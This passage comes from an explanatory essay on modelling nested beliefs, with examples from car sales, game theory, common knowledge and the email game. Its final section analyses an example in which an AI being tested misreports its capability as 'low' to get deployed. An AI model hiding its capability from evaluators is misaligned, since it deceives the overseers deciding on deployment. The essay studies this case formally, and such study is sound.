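A modeller could easily add a variable E, with the value 1 if the buyer is entitled to rely on the seller, and another variable for whether he has her permission to take the money. The value of E depends on facts, such as a long friendship or a promise, and on a norm that turns those facts into an entitlement. Similarly, offside in football depends on where the players stand, which a camera can record, and on the offside rule. If the football authorities change the rule, a player can be offside in the same position where he was onside last season.

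The norm could be a belief that both parties hold and know each other to hold. This account works well for much of commercial life. A signature binds people largely because they treat it as binding, and if everyone stopped doing so, it would no longer bind anyone. The account also fits a friendship in which both friends understand what they owe each other.

But consent can't depend only on shared belief. Suppose everyone in a town, including the servants, believes that masters may open their servants' letters. If shared belief were enough, the masters would need no consent. Many people would say that the town is mistaken and the masters do need consent, but nobody in the town believes this, so no variable for their beliefs has it as a value. The termite story raises a similar problem in our own society. Most of Sommers's participants thought that the deceived buyers had consented, but the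 law lets such buyers cancel, and counting opinions doesn't show which is right. Philosophers disagree about whether anything other than the standards people accept could settle the question.

A model of the buyer doesn't have to settle that. It needs a variable for what each person believes to be permitted, because those beliefs affect behaviour. A seller who thinks that all is fair in selling cars will lie more readily. To represent what she values, it also needs the rule that she applies herself, and this belongs in an equation. Suppose a betrayal is as bad for her as losing $3,000, on top of the $1,000 for being lied to. Using L for the lie and O for her gain in thousands of dollars, as before,

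u = O − L − 3LE.

Being lied to about a faulty car is worth −6 to her if E is 0 and −9 if E is 1. This covers only betrayal by lying, so the friend who repeats a secret would need another term. Her equation for E might be "1 if we are friends or he gave me his word". The seller might accept every fact in the model, including what he knew and what she believed, and still set E to 0 because he thinks friendship doesn't count in business. They disagree about the equation for E, and more evidence about either person's mind would not settle it.

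Setting E to 1 from outside, while leaving their history and beliefs alone, would not change what either of them does. In that respect E resembles a variable that merely summarises an intention. But the seller's beliefs and goals determine his intention, whereas E also depends on a standard that somebody has to supply. If the buyer later comes to think that friends owe each other no more in a sale than strangers do, the same lie counts as −6 instead of −9, even though the seller's state of mind that day was the same.

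## How does one person's model hold another person's model?

In the trust game, Karl's decision whether to share depends partly on how much he thinks Rosa expects him to share. Game theorists represent this second-order belief as a single number. To explain where the number comes from, a causal model of Karl has to contain some version of Rosa's reasoning, which may contain a version of his.

### A belief about a belief

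One person's beliefs about another's beliefs are easiest to model when both people start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have seen. For this case, Milch and Koller (2013), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, add nested beliefs to a Bayesian network. They make each belief a variable, with arrows into it from what the person who holds it has observed, and add the inner belief before the outer one.

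Suppose one car buyer in ten secretly asks a mechanic to look at the car, and the mechanic never misses a fault. The inner variable is 1 if the buyer thinks the car has at least a 5/6 chance of being sound. Its causes are what the seller and the mechanic told her. The outer variable is the seller's estimate of the probability that she will believe him if he says the car is sound. Its cause is his inspection report. If the report shows a fault, the outer variable is 0.9, because she will disbelieve him only if she asked a mechanic. If he has no report, he thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the car has a fault and a 0.1 chance that she asked a mechanic. That gives a 2% chance that a mechanic has found a fault, so the outer variable is 0.98. If the report shows a sound car, it is 1. The arrows all run from observations to beliefs, so the graph has no loop.

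Milch and Koller's example is an international crisis. They ask whether Iraq, if it starts to build a missile, gives a probability of at least 0.3 to the United States becoming at least 90% sure that Iraq has bought anthrax. Their algorithm needs one calculation on the network for each belief in the chain, so longer chains take only a little more computation. Each calculation becomes slow, however, when many observations are relevant.

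The method has two restrictions. All differences between people's beliefs must come from different observations, and the algorithm can work out the decisions of only one person in the model. The car sale breaks the second restriction, because the seller and the buyer both make decisions and each has to anticipate the other.

### Starting from a fixed rule

One way to avoid an endless regress of people modeling each other is to start with an agent who doesn't reason about anyone else. This agent, at depth 0, follows a fixed rule. An agent at depth 1 reasons about an agent at depth 0, and so on.

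We assume the depth-0 buyer buys whenever she hears "sound". A depth-1 seller who wants only the sale predicts this, so he says "sound" whatever he knows about the car. A seller who wants her to know the truth still reports any fault he knows about. A depth-2 buyer takes both kinds of seller into account, and after hearing "sound" she gives the car a 0.91 chance of being sound. She is the buyer in the original table of equations, where the equation for B already contained a small model of the seller. We can now move that model out of the equation and write it as variables, with subscripts that show the depth of the imagined person each copy describes.

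| Copied variable | What it holds | Value | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | Share of cars that have the fault | 0.2 | background |
| K₁ | Share of sellers who know whether their car has the fault | 0.8 | background |
| G₁ | Share of sellers who want only the sale | 0.25 | background |
| S₁ | The rule by which a seller decides what to say | "Faulty" only if he knows of a fault and wants her to know | D₀ |
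| D₀ | The rule by which that seller expects her to decide | Buy after hearing "sound" | background |

The values are shares and rules because she doesn't know which kind of car or seller she has met. All five copies have a path to B. When the real seller says "sound" and S₁ is the rule in the table, her belief is

B = (1 − F₁) / (1 − F₁ + F₁(1 − K₁) + F₁K₁G₁) = 0.8 / 0.88 = 0.91.

The denominator adds up the sound cars, the faulty cars whose sellers don't know, and the faulty cars whose sellers lie. D₀ and the real D both describe a buyer's choice, but they are different variables. An arrow runs from D₀ to S₁, and the path continues through B to D without returning to D₀, so the graph has no loop. The graph has 12 variables, seven for the real sale and five copies.

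In the larger graph, the equation for B stays the same when the buyer's view of sellers changes. Setting G₁ to 1 lowers B to 0.8, and she refuses the car. G₁ can still be out of date, and the model should allow this because a buyer can be wrong about sellers.

The inference still happens, inside the equations. The equation for B applies Bayes' rule to imagined sellers, and the equation for S₁ computes the best thing for a seller to say. Chandra and colleagues are therefore partly right that a single causal network can't represent "Alice thinks Bob thinks". The graph can list what each imagined person assumes, but it doesn't show their reasoning.

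The real seller still follows a fixed equation. If he reasons about this buyer too, he needs copies of her belief, her choice and her five variables, because he may be wrong about what she assumes. These seven copies bring the total to 19 variables. If he thinks her G₁ is 0.25 when it is really 0.9, he will tell a lie that she doesn't believe.

The number of models grows faster when there are more people. Among n people, each person's model contains models of the n − 1 others, and each of those contains models of n − 1 others. The table shows the number of models one person has to hold.

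| People | One level of nesting | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 84 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 819 |

The prediction can also depend on how many levels of nesting the model includes. Suppose 90% of sellers want only the sale, and a seller tells the truth if lying gains him nothing. The depth-2 buyer then puts the probability that a car described as "sound" really is sound at only 0.81, and refuses it. The depth-3 seller expects this refusal, so he has nothing to gain by lying and tells the truth. The depth-4 buyer therefore believes him and buys, and the depth-5 seller lies again. In the original market, every buyer from depth 2 upwards makes the same choice.

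### What the imagined people can disagree about

In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), players hold different beliefs about how many steps of reasoning others take. Step-0 players choose at random. Each higher player assumes that nobody thinks as far as he does and gives the best reply to a mixture of all the players below him, in their true relative proportions. The average number of steps determines the share of players at each step.

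A common test is a game in which everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random players average 50, so a step-1 player picks 33. If players take 1.5 steps of reasoning on average, there are three step-1 players for every two random ones. A step-2 player therefore expects an average of 40 and picks 27. A step-3 player picks 24. If everyone reasoned without limit and expected the same of everyone else, they would all pick 0. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players agree about the rules and the payoffs and disagree only about how other people reason.

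Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, allow much wider disagreement. They extend the planner that Baker and colleagues used for the hungry student, who keeps a probability for each arrangement of food trucks. In an interactive version, he keeps a probability for each combination of an arrangement and a model of another person. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines these combinations one level at a time:

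IS₀ = S, and ISₗ = S × Mₗ₋₁,

where S is the set of physical states, M is the set of models of the other agent, and the subscript is the level of nesting. (A POMDP is the partially observable Markov decision process behind the student's planner.) Some models in M are simple, such as a person who acts at random. Others have beliefs, payoffs and a planner of their own. These can differ from the first agent in what they want, what they can see, what actions they have and how they think the world works.

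Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a game with two doors. A player loses 100 points for opening the door with a tiger behind it and gains 10 for opening the door with a prize. He loses one point each time he listens, and listening locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. On his last turn, he should open a door only if he is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one, because at 90% his expected score is 10 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −1, the same as for listening. Two growls from the left make him 97% sure that the tiger is there.

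When there is a second player, the tiger moves to a random place if either player opens a door. If the first player treats the other as noise that opens a door on 20% of turns, the two growls make him only 95% sure where the tiger is, because it may have moved between them. If he models the other player instead, he can work out what she has probably heard and whether she is ready to open a door. He also hears a creak, with 90% accuracy, when she opens one. To update his belief, he has to predict her action, imagine what she then hears, and update her belief inside his own.

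Neither player can observe or change the other's model directly. An intervention in an SCM can set the buyer's belief to any value, but a persuader has to change something the buyer will observe.

Each level of nesting multiplies the computation this planning requires. If a player considers up to M models at each level, planning with l levels means solving on the order of Mˡ planning problems. With ten kinds of seller, each considering ten kinds of buyer, that is about 100 problems, and another level makes it about 1,000. A player who stops early keeps the calculation finite but may fail to predict an opponent who reasons further.

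*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) represents each mental model as a separate diagram, called a block, which has decision and utility variables for several agents. An extra variable gives one agent's probability that another agent is using a particular block. In the paper's baseball example, Alice decides whether her runner should try to steal a base, and Bob decides whether his team should guard against it. Experts have recommended stealing. Bob thinks there is a 70% chance that Alice is a depth-0 agent, who will simply follow their advice, and a 30% chance that she will work out her best move.

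In another version, Bob believes that the runner is slow but thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice believes the runner is fast. They can disagree even if they have seen the same evidence. Similarly, a car buyer could think that 20% of cars have the fault and that the seller puts the figure at 5%, although both have read the same statistics. Milch and Koller's method excludes differences of opinion that don't come from different information. Gal and Pfeffer also separate the best action in a block from the action an agent actually takes, so Bob can expect Alice to reason well and then give in to pressure.

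Gal and Pfeffer turn the blocks into one large diagram in much the same way as we unrolled the car sale. Each block needs one copy of any event that comes before all decisions, but a copy per agent of any event that follows a decision, because each agent may expect a different decision. They prove that the result has no loops, provided that no agent models itself in a circle. The diagram's size is at most the size of a block times the number of blocks times the number of agents. If ten people all use the same model of everybody at a given depth, three blocks can replace the 819 models in the table. Two blocks may refer to each other, in which case the modeller has to solve for both agents' choices together, as in a game.

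Probabilistic programs express the same idea in fewer lines. A probabilistic program makes random choices, and an inference command works out which choices are likely given some observation. To represent the buyer, the program draws a car and a seller at random, calls another program to find out what that seller would say, and keeps only the cases in which he says "sound". The seller's program can run its own inference by calling the buyer's program with the depth reduced by one. At depth 0 it returns the fixed rule. The code stays the same length however deep the nesting goes, whereas the unrolled graph grows with every level, but the computer still has to carry out all the inner inferences. Each call can use different assumptions, so the programmer can choose what the people in the program disagree about.

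### How deep people go

Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted the choices in many experimental games. At that average, about 56% of players take one step or none, 25% take two, and 19% take more. But choices in a game may understate how many steps people can take. Someone who could reason through five steps should still stop at two if she thinks everybody else stops at one. The estimate from Oey and colleagues' lying game was at least two levels.

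Studies that use stories find that people can follow many more levels. Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998), in *Theory-of-Mind Deficits and Causal Attributions*, gave students short stories and asked about the characters' nested mental states and, to check memory, about plain facts. The students did well up to about four levels and made many more errors at the fifth, while still remembering the facts well. A fifth-level question about the car sale might be whether the buyer suspects that the seller hopes that she thinks that the mechanic believes that the dealer wants to cheat her.

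O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The Ease and Extent of Recursive Mindreading*, argued that earlier tests had serious flaws. In their own study, participants either read a description of the characters' mental states or watched the characters interact. The researchers concluded that people can follow at least seven levels of nested mental states, and that watching may be easier than reading.

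That would make mental states an exception, because people usually manage only one or two levels of other kinds of recursion. Wilson, Apperly and colleagues (2023) questioned this in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* They thought people could do well on the existing tasks without reasoning at five levels, so they designed stricter ones. At the fifth level, about 80% of answers were right on the original tasks, but fewer than 20% on the stricter ones. Large bonuses, unlimited time and training in a strategy raised the score on the stricter tasks to a little under half. Even so, people don't seem to reason at five levels easily or routinely.

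The stories and the games also measure different skills. A story provides every level in words, and the question follows a single path, from the buyer to the seller to the buyer to the mechanic to the dealer. A player in a game has to build the levels herself and may need the whole tree, which contains 1,364 models for five people and five levels.

### When another level is worth it

Thinking about the seller changes what the buyer does only in some markets. In the original market, the depth-0 and depth-2 buyers both buy whenever they hear "sound", and both gain $400 per car offered on average. In the market where 90% of sellers want only the sale, the depth-0 buyer still buys and loses $120 per car offered, while the depth-2 buyer refuses and loses nothing.

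Rock-paper-scissors also rewards reasoning one level deeper than the opponent. Gal and Pfeffer give both players a program that predicts Alice's next move from her past ones. If it predicts rock and Bob expects her to follow it, he plays paper. If she expects paper, she plays scissors, and if he expects scissors, he plays rock. If she expects rock, she plays paper. She has only three moves, so deeper reasoning repeats these answers.

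Gal and Pfeffer built a player that used recent rounds to estimate its opponent's depth of reasoning. In matches of 3,000 rounds, it beat all ten of the leading programs from a competition. The researchers had limited those programs to the last 100 rounds of history, while their own player used only four. They had also stopped the competition's winning program from playing at random when it was losing, which would have hidden its reasoning. The result shows that estimating an opponent's depth can help a player win, but not that their player would have won the original competition.

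De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?*, used four competitive games to compare simulated agents that reasoned about each other to different depths. Agents that reasoned about an opponent's mind did clearly better than agents that didn't, and agents that also reasoned about how the opponent saw them did better still. A third level of reasoning added much less. In a later study of simulated negotiations, they found that theory of mind helped little when the situation was predictable and more when it kept changing.

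*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* draws a stronger lesson from the negotiations, that deep reasoning can do harm in simple situations. It uses up computation, and an agent that stops at the wrong level may reach a false conclusion. The author, Nikolos Gurney, therefore makes the use of theory of mind a variable with causes of its own. It is 0 if the agent doesn't think about the other's mind, 1 if it does but rejects the conclusion, and 2 if it accepts it. The agent starts to think about the other's mind if

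λ₁A + λ₂(1 − T) + λ₃|R − 1| > θ.

A is how much the two agents' information differs. T is how easily the agent could find a good move by analysis alone, and R is the agent's sophistication divided by its estimate of the other agent's. The three λs are weights and θ is a threshold. Whether the agent then accepts its conclusion depends on how informative the other's behaviour is, how sophisticated the agent is and how complex the conflict is.

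Gurney says theory of mind is useful only when there is a difference in information, because otherwise there is nothing to find out. The formula doesn't require one. If every weight is 1 and the threshold θ is 0.8, an agent with no difference in information (A = 0), T = 0.1 and R = 1 scores 0.9 and starts to think about the other's mind. He acknowledges that multiplying by A would match the idea better, but keeps the sum because people sometimes seem to think about other minds when they have little reason to.

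The formula also has no term for whether the conclusion would change what the agent does. The buyer knows equally little about the car in both markets, so the formula could easily give the same answer in both, although thinking about the seller would help her in only one. Gurney includes a comparison of benefits and drawbacks in the decision to add another round of reasoning, but not in the decision to begin. The model is a theoretical proposal that Gurney plans to test in simulations and then with people working alongside machines, but he has not yet fixed the weights or the exact form of several equations.

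In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) propose that an agent reasoning about other people's minds builds a branching tree in which each imagined person is a separate node. The agent's own sophistication limits how far the tree can grow, and its estimate of another person's sophistication limits how deeply it imagines that person thinking. The agent stops adding levels when the expected gain in confidence doesn't justify the effort.

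One way Gurney and Marsella calculate confidence is to give each candidate explanation of someone's behaviour a fit f between 0 and 1, then take 1 minus the product of the (1 − f) values. The buyer with a faulty car might consider that the seller lied, or that he never had it inspected. If each explanation has a fit of 0.8, her confidence is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, even though the two explanations are equally good. Gurney and Marsella accept this because the number measures whether the behaviour makes sense, not whether the chosen explanation is right. An agent that stops reasoning at high confidence could therefore stop before it has worked out whether the seller lied. They have also written a program that implements their definitions, which shows that the definitions are consistent with each other but not that people reason this way.

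## Can an endless series of beliefs about beliefs be a single variable?

Stopping a chain of imagined buyers and sellers at a fixed rule often does no harm, because another level wouldn't change what anyone does. But when two people gain only if they act together, each needs to be sure that the other is sure. Game theorists can store the whole endless series of beliefs in one variable per person. The method fits easily into a causal graph if everyone's beliefs come from the same starting probabilities, and much less easily if they don't.

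### What an announcement adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, though each student may think that only she knows. If one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969.

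An announcement can change what people do even if it tells them nothing new about the world. Suppose Ann and Ben both have barbecue sauce on their faces after a picnic. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners wipe their faces. Ann and Ben already knew that somebody was messy. But after the announcement, Ann can reason that if her own face were clean, Ben would see only clean faces and would wipe his at the first ring. He doesn't, so she wipes hers at the second ring. Ben reasons the same way and wipes his at the second ring too. With ten messy diners, all ten wipe their faces at the tenth ring. A model that records only whether each diner knows that somebody is messy can't explain why the announcement changes what they do.

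### The email game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a long finite chain of knowledge can lead to very different behaviour from common knowledge. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, work through the argument with numbers for two players, Lizzi and Joanna.

Each player chooses A or B. On ordinary days, which have a probability of 0.51, both get 2 if both choose A. On special days, both get 2 if both choose B, and a player who chooses A gets 0. A player who chooses B alone loses 4 on any day.

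Only Lizzi learns what kind of day it is. On a special day her computer emails Joanna's, Joanna's computer confirms automatically, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance, say 1%, of getting lost, and a lost message ends the exchange. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent. If Joanna's computer has sent one, Joanna knows that the day is special and that Lizzi knows it. If Lizzi's computer has sent two, Lizzi knows that Joanna knows the day is special.

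On a special day the computers send 100 messages on average, yet rational players never choose B:

- If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, there is a 99% chance that the day is ordinary, so she chooses A.
- If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, either that message got lost (1%) or it arrived and the reply got lost (0.99%). There is therefore a 50.25% chance that Joanna heard nothing and will choose A. B is worth at most 2 × 0.4975 − 4 × 0.5025 = −1.015 to Lizzi, and A is worth 0, so she chooses A.
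- If Joanna's computer has sent one message, the same arithmetic tells her that Lizzi has more likely than not sent only one, and will choose A. So Joanna chooses A as well.

The argument repeats for every number of messages. If it were common knowledge that the day was special, both players could choose B and get 2, because neither would gain by switching to A.

A model with any fixed depth predicts that Lizzi chooses B once her computer has sent enough messages, whereas a model with the endless series predicts that she never does. Suppose a depth-0 player chooses B as soon as she knows that the day is special. A depth-1 Lizzi then chooses B once her computer has sent two messages, a depth-3 Lizzi waits for three, and a depth-5 Lizzi waits for four.

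The result also needs an endless series of beliefs about rationality. Lizzi should choose B if she thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that Joanna will choose it. If she is fairly sure that Joanna stops worrying after ten messages, she should choose B once her own computer has sent eleven messages.

Even an unreliable loudspeaker would serve the players better than email. Suppose it announces special days, and each player hears it 99% of the time, independently of the other. If each chooses B on hearing it, a player who has heard it expects a payoff of 2 × 0.99 − 4 × 0.01 = 1.94. Even when both hear it, they don't have common knowledge, because neither can be certain that the other heard. But each is 99% sure that the other did, 99% sure that the other is 99% sure, and so on. Game theorists call this common p-belief, here with p = 0.99. A chain of emails can't produce it, because whoever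 sent the last message thinks the message probably got lost.

### Do people notice the difference?

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, asked people whether they would risk working with a partner for a larger reward. The participants learned the payoffs privately, from a messenger who told both partners, or from a loudspeaker. More people took the risk after the loudspeaker than in the other conditions. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people represent common knowledge as a category of its own. A 2019 replication with 247 participants found the same pattern. At the three lower levels of knowledge, 39%, 43% and 55% chose to work together, compared with 70% under common knowledge. The replicators excluded another 345 participants, more than they kept.

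De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, directly asked people what they think others believe. In one story, Edward and Sally watch a car crash together while watering their garden. In another, Edward sees the crash alone, and Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and that Edward saw it. When the two watched together, the 60 participants were 88% confident that Edward knew of the crash and 73% confident about a belief nested six levels deep.

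The participants also judged a sentence with 18 levels, which nobody could follow. They chose which of three commentators they agreed with about whether Edward would be justified in believing it, rather than saying whether he did believe it. After the shared crash, 63% agreed with the commentator who thought the belief was justified, compared with 23% when only Sally knew about Edward. In a second study with videos, the figures were 90% for a public event and 18% for a private one. So people mostly draw the right inference from public events, but a minority also draw it when they shouldn't.

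Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, found that this second mistake can be expensive. In their game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They lose very little if both go to the canteen and slightly more if both go to their offices. They can lose up to $9.21 if they separate, or if anyone goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later.

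Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague arriving at 9:00, who has to go to the office. So the canteen is risky at 8:50, which makes it risky at 8:40, and so on back to the earliest bus. The only safe strategy is for both players always to go to the office, which would leave each with $9.80 of their initial $10 after ten rounds. The 680 online players kept $2.36 on average. They chose the canteen about 90% of the time at 8:40 and about half the time at 8:50. When participants, including two groups of students, were later asked about safe arrival times, fewer than 4% answered that no arrival time would be safe.

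Given what the others were doing, the canteen was a reasonable choice at 8:40. The colleague had arrived either at 8:30, when nearly everyone goes to the canteen, or at 8:50, when half do, so going to the canteen matched the colleague's choice about 75% of the time and going to the office about 25%. So the choices alone don't show that people confuse a few levels of knowledge with common knowledge, but the answers about a safe time suggest that many do. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) goes further and proposes that only ideally rational people share common knowledge, and that theories about such people don't predict what the rest of us will do.

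### One label for every level

De Freitas and colleagues point out that common knowledge has a finite description if the description can refer to itself, such as "Edward and Sally both know about the crash, and both know all of this." In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi used a similar idea for endless beliefs of any kind. He gave each player a type, a single label that stands for the player's private information and whole belief hierarchy. In the email game, the number on a player's screen is her type. Seeing a 2 determines what Lizzi thinks about the day, what she thinks Joanna thinks, and every level above.

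The car sale needs only two states of the world if the buyer knows that the seller has had his car inspected.

| State of the world | The car | Seller's type | Buyer's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty | Certain of state 1 | 0.2 for state 1, 0.8 for state 2 |
| 2 | Sound | Certain of state 2 | 0.2 for state 1, 0.8 for state 2 |

Each type is a probability distribution over the rows, and the rows contain types, so we can find any belief by looking up one row after another.

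1. The buyer gives the fault a probability of 0.2, and the seller is certain of it.
2. She looks up his type in both rows, so she gives a probability of 0.2 to his being certain that the car is faulty. He looks up her type in row 1, so he is certain that she gives the fault 0.2.
3. She sees that in both rows he is certain about her figure, so she is certain that he is certain that she gives the fault 0.2.

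We can continue for as long as we like, because every answer leads back to one of the two rows. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, give the general rule. If the true state is ω, the probability that person i expects person j to give to state ω″ is

Σ bᵢ(ω′ | ω) × bⱼ(ω″ | ω′),

where bᵢ(ω′ | ω) is the probability that i gives to ω′ when the true state is ω, and the sum runs over all states ω′. For example, the buyer expects the seller to give the fault 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, although she knows that his actual figure is either 1 or 0.

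A table this small leaves out most of the beliefs people could have. Suppose a rival dealer convinces the seller that the buyer gives the fault a probability of 0.5. An intervention can't set the seller's type to one with that belief, because the table has no state in which the buyer's probability is 0.5. The modeller has to add one, and then perhaps another for a buyer who suspects what the dealer told the seller.

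In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved that a complete set of types exists. It contains every coherent belief hierarchy about a given set of basic facts. A hierarchy is coherent if its levels agree with each other. For example, if a buyer gives the fault a probability of 0.2, the probabilities she gives to the fault combined with each thing the seller might believe must add up to 0.2. In the complete set, there is a one-to-one correspondence between types and probability distributions over the basic facts and the other people's types.

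The proof assumes that the set of basic facts is compact, as any finite set is, and that people take one another's beliefs to be coherent at every level of the hierarchy. Under these assumptions, an endless series of beliefs can be the value of a single variable. The variable has infinitely many possible values even if the only basic fact is whether the car has a fault, because the buyer's first-order belief alone can be any probability from 0 to 1.

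### Drawing the types by chance

A causal model also has to specify where the types come from. Harsanyi's answer was the common prior, one probability distribution over all combinations of types that everybody knows and starts from. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, define a player's beliefs as what remains of the common prior once she has learned her own type:

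P(others' types | own type) = P(others' types and own type) / P(own type).

Suppose again that one buyer in ten secretly asks a mechanic to check the car, and the mechanic is always right. The common prior is then a table with six cells.

| | Buyer asked nobody | Mechanic found a fault | Mechanic found no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller knows of a fault | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Seller knows the car is sound | 0.72 | 0 | 0.08 |

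A seller who knows of a fault thinks there is a 0.02/0.20 = 10% chance that a mechanic has warned the buyer. A buyer who asked nobody thinks there is a 0.18/0.90 = 20% chance of a fault. A buyer whose mechanic found a fault is certain of it, and knows that the seller thinks there is a 90% chance she asked nobody. All higher levels of beliefs about beliefs can be calculated from the same six numbers.

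This fits an ordinary causal graph. A chance variable determines the cell and has arrows to the seller's type and the buyer's type. The seller's type has an arrow to what he says, and his words and the buyer's type have arrows to her decision. The graph has no cycles, and once the modeller supplies policies for the two decisions, the model is an ordinary SCM. The email game fits in the same way, with one chance variable for the kind of day and others for whether each message gets lost.

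The basic facts can be more complicated than whether a car has a fault. In *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) let each state of nature be a causal model, so that players can be unsure what causes what. Each player works out what an action would do in every candidate model, then weights the results by the probability she assigns to each model. Suppose a seller thinks there is a 70% chance that his words influence the buyer's belief, and a 30% chance that she ignores them and will refuse. Saying "sound" is then worth 0.7 × $5,000 = $3,500 to him.

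As in Milch and Koller's method, people with a common prior can disagree only because they have learned different things. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. So a buyer who thinks the fault is 20% likely and a seller who thinks it is 5% likely cannot have a common prior if both figures are common knowledge. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a game theory textbook for the result that, among all possible structures of belief, those with a common prior form a set of measure zero. A structure picked at random would therefore almost certainly lack one.

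### An AI that misjudges its test

Foxabbott and colleagues drop the common prior. They start from multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which also form the blocks in Gal and Pfeffer's networks. In their example, a human tests an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI knows its capability and reports "high" or "low", and the human then decides whether to deploy it. The human is testing its honesty, but the AI thinks she is testing whether it is too capable to deploy.

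| | The real game | The game the AI thinks it is playing |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The capability and the report | Only the report |
| Her payoff if she deploys the AI | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if it isn't | 1 if the capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Her payoff if she doesn't | 0 | 0 |
| The AI's payoff | 1 if she deploys it, −1 if not | The same |

The two games have different graphs because only the real one has an arrow from the AI's capability to the human's decision. To add beliefs, Foxabbott and colleagues define a subjective MAID as a diagram of a game together with each agent's probabilities for all the subjective MAIDs in the model. The example needs two, S_H and S_A.

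| Subjective MAID | Game | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_H (the true one) | The real game | S_H | S_A |
| S_A | The game the AI imagines | S_A | S_A |

These two rows work like the table of types. In reality, the human is right about the game and knows what the AI gets wrong. The AI is certain of S_A, and in S_A the human is also certain of S_A, so the AI thinks its view of the test is common knowledge.

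The subjective MAIDs have to satisfy a coherence condition:

Pᵢ^S({S′ : Pᵢ^S′ = Pᵢ^S}) = 1 for every agent i and every subjective MAID S.

Pᵢ^S denotes agent i's beliefs in S. The condition requires agents to know their own beliefs, so each agent must assign all its probability to subjective MAIDs in which it has its actual beliefs. The AI meets this condition because it is certain of S_A in both S_H and S_A. If S_A described the AI as unsure about the test, the AI would be wrong about its own beliefs.

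A common prior p would have to satisfy another condition:

p(S′) = Σ Pᵢ^S(S′) × p(S) for every S′ and every agent i,

where the sum runs over all S. The prior probability of S′ must equal the average probability that each agent gives it. For the AI and the true model S_H, this means

p(S_H) = 0 × p(S_H) + 0 × p(S_A) = 0,

because the AI gives S_H no probability in either row. But the human is certain of S_H, and nobody can become certain of something by updating from a probability of zero. The two sets of beliefs therefore can't have a common prior.

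Foxabbott and colleagues call the whole structure an incomplete information MAID and don't give it a single graph. Each subjective MAID has a graph, but the links between subjective MAIDs only record which one an agent has in mind. S_A has a link to itself, which would be a loop in a causal graph. If the agents had a common prior, a chance variable could determine which subjective MAID is true, and the two graphs could become parts of a larger one. Without a common prior, Foxabbott and colleagues leave open how the state of the world comes about. An outside modeller could still supply her own probabilities for how often an AI misjudges its test, but the agents' beliefs wouldn't follow from those probabilities.

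### What the two players should do

If everyone knew the real game, the human could deploy the AI only when its report was honest, so the AI would always be honest and each would get 1. In the game that the AI imagines, it does well to report "low" every time, and the human deploys it if it says "low" because she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from doing so. So in the real test, we might expect an AI with high capability to hide it and the human to refuse to deploy it. The AI would then get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and the human 0.9.

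In a Nash equilibrium, nobody expects to gain by changing only their own policy. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that an incomplete information MAID has at least one Nash equilibrium if it is finite and every agent remembers its own earlier decisions and observations. But these equilibria can include strange expectations. For example, the AI might always report "low". In the real game, the human deploys it only if it is honest, but in the game the AI imagines, she would decide at random.

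This is an equilibrium. The human is certain that she is in the real game, so what she would do in the other game doesn't affect her expected payoff. The AI expects a random decision whatever it reports, so reporting "low" is as good as any other report. But the AI thinks the human is playing the game it imagines, where always deploying the AI would give her 0.4 and deciding at random would give her 0.2. The AI therefore expects her to act irrationally, and nothing in its beliefs explains why she would.

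To rule this out, Foxabbott and colleagues replace the endless series with one of finite depth, which they solve from the bottom up, as in the car sale with a depth-0 buyer. They find the best response of an agent who faces only fixed policies, treat it as a fixed policy in the level above, and repeat this until they reach the real game. In the example, they assume the AI thinks the human expects an honest report.

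| Step | Who decides | What she or it takes as fixed | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human as the AI imagines her | The AI reports honestly | Deploy it if it reports "low" |
| 2 | The AI | The human deploys it if it reports "low" | Always report "low" |
| 3 | The real human | The AI always reports "low" | Deploy it only if the report matches its capability |

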